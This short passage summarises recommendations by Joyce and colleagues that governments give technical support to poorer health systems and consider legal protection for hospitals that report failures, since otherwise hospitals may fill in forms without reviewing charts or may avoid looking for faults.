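Joyce and colleagues want governments to make technical support available to poorer health systems, and to consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about failures. Hospitals without technical support may respond to a strict rule by completing the forms but not reading the charts. Legal protection matters because a hospital that looks for faults otherwise takes on a legal risk it could avoid by not looking.
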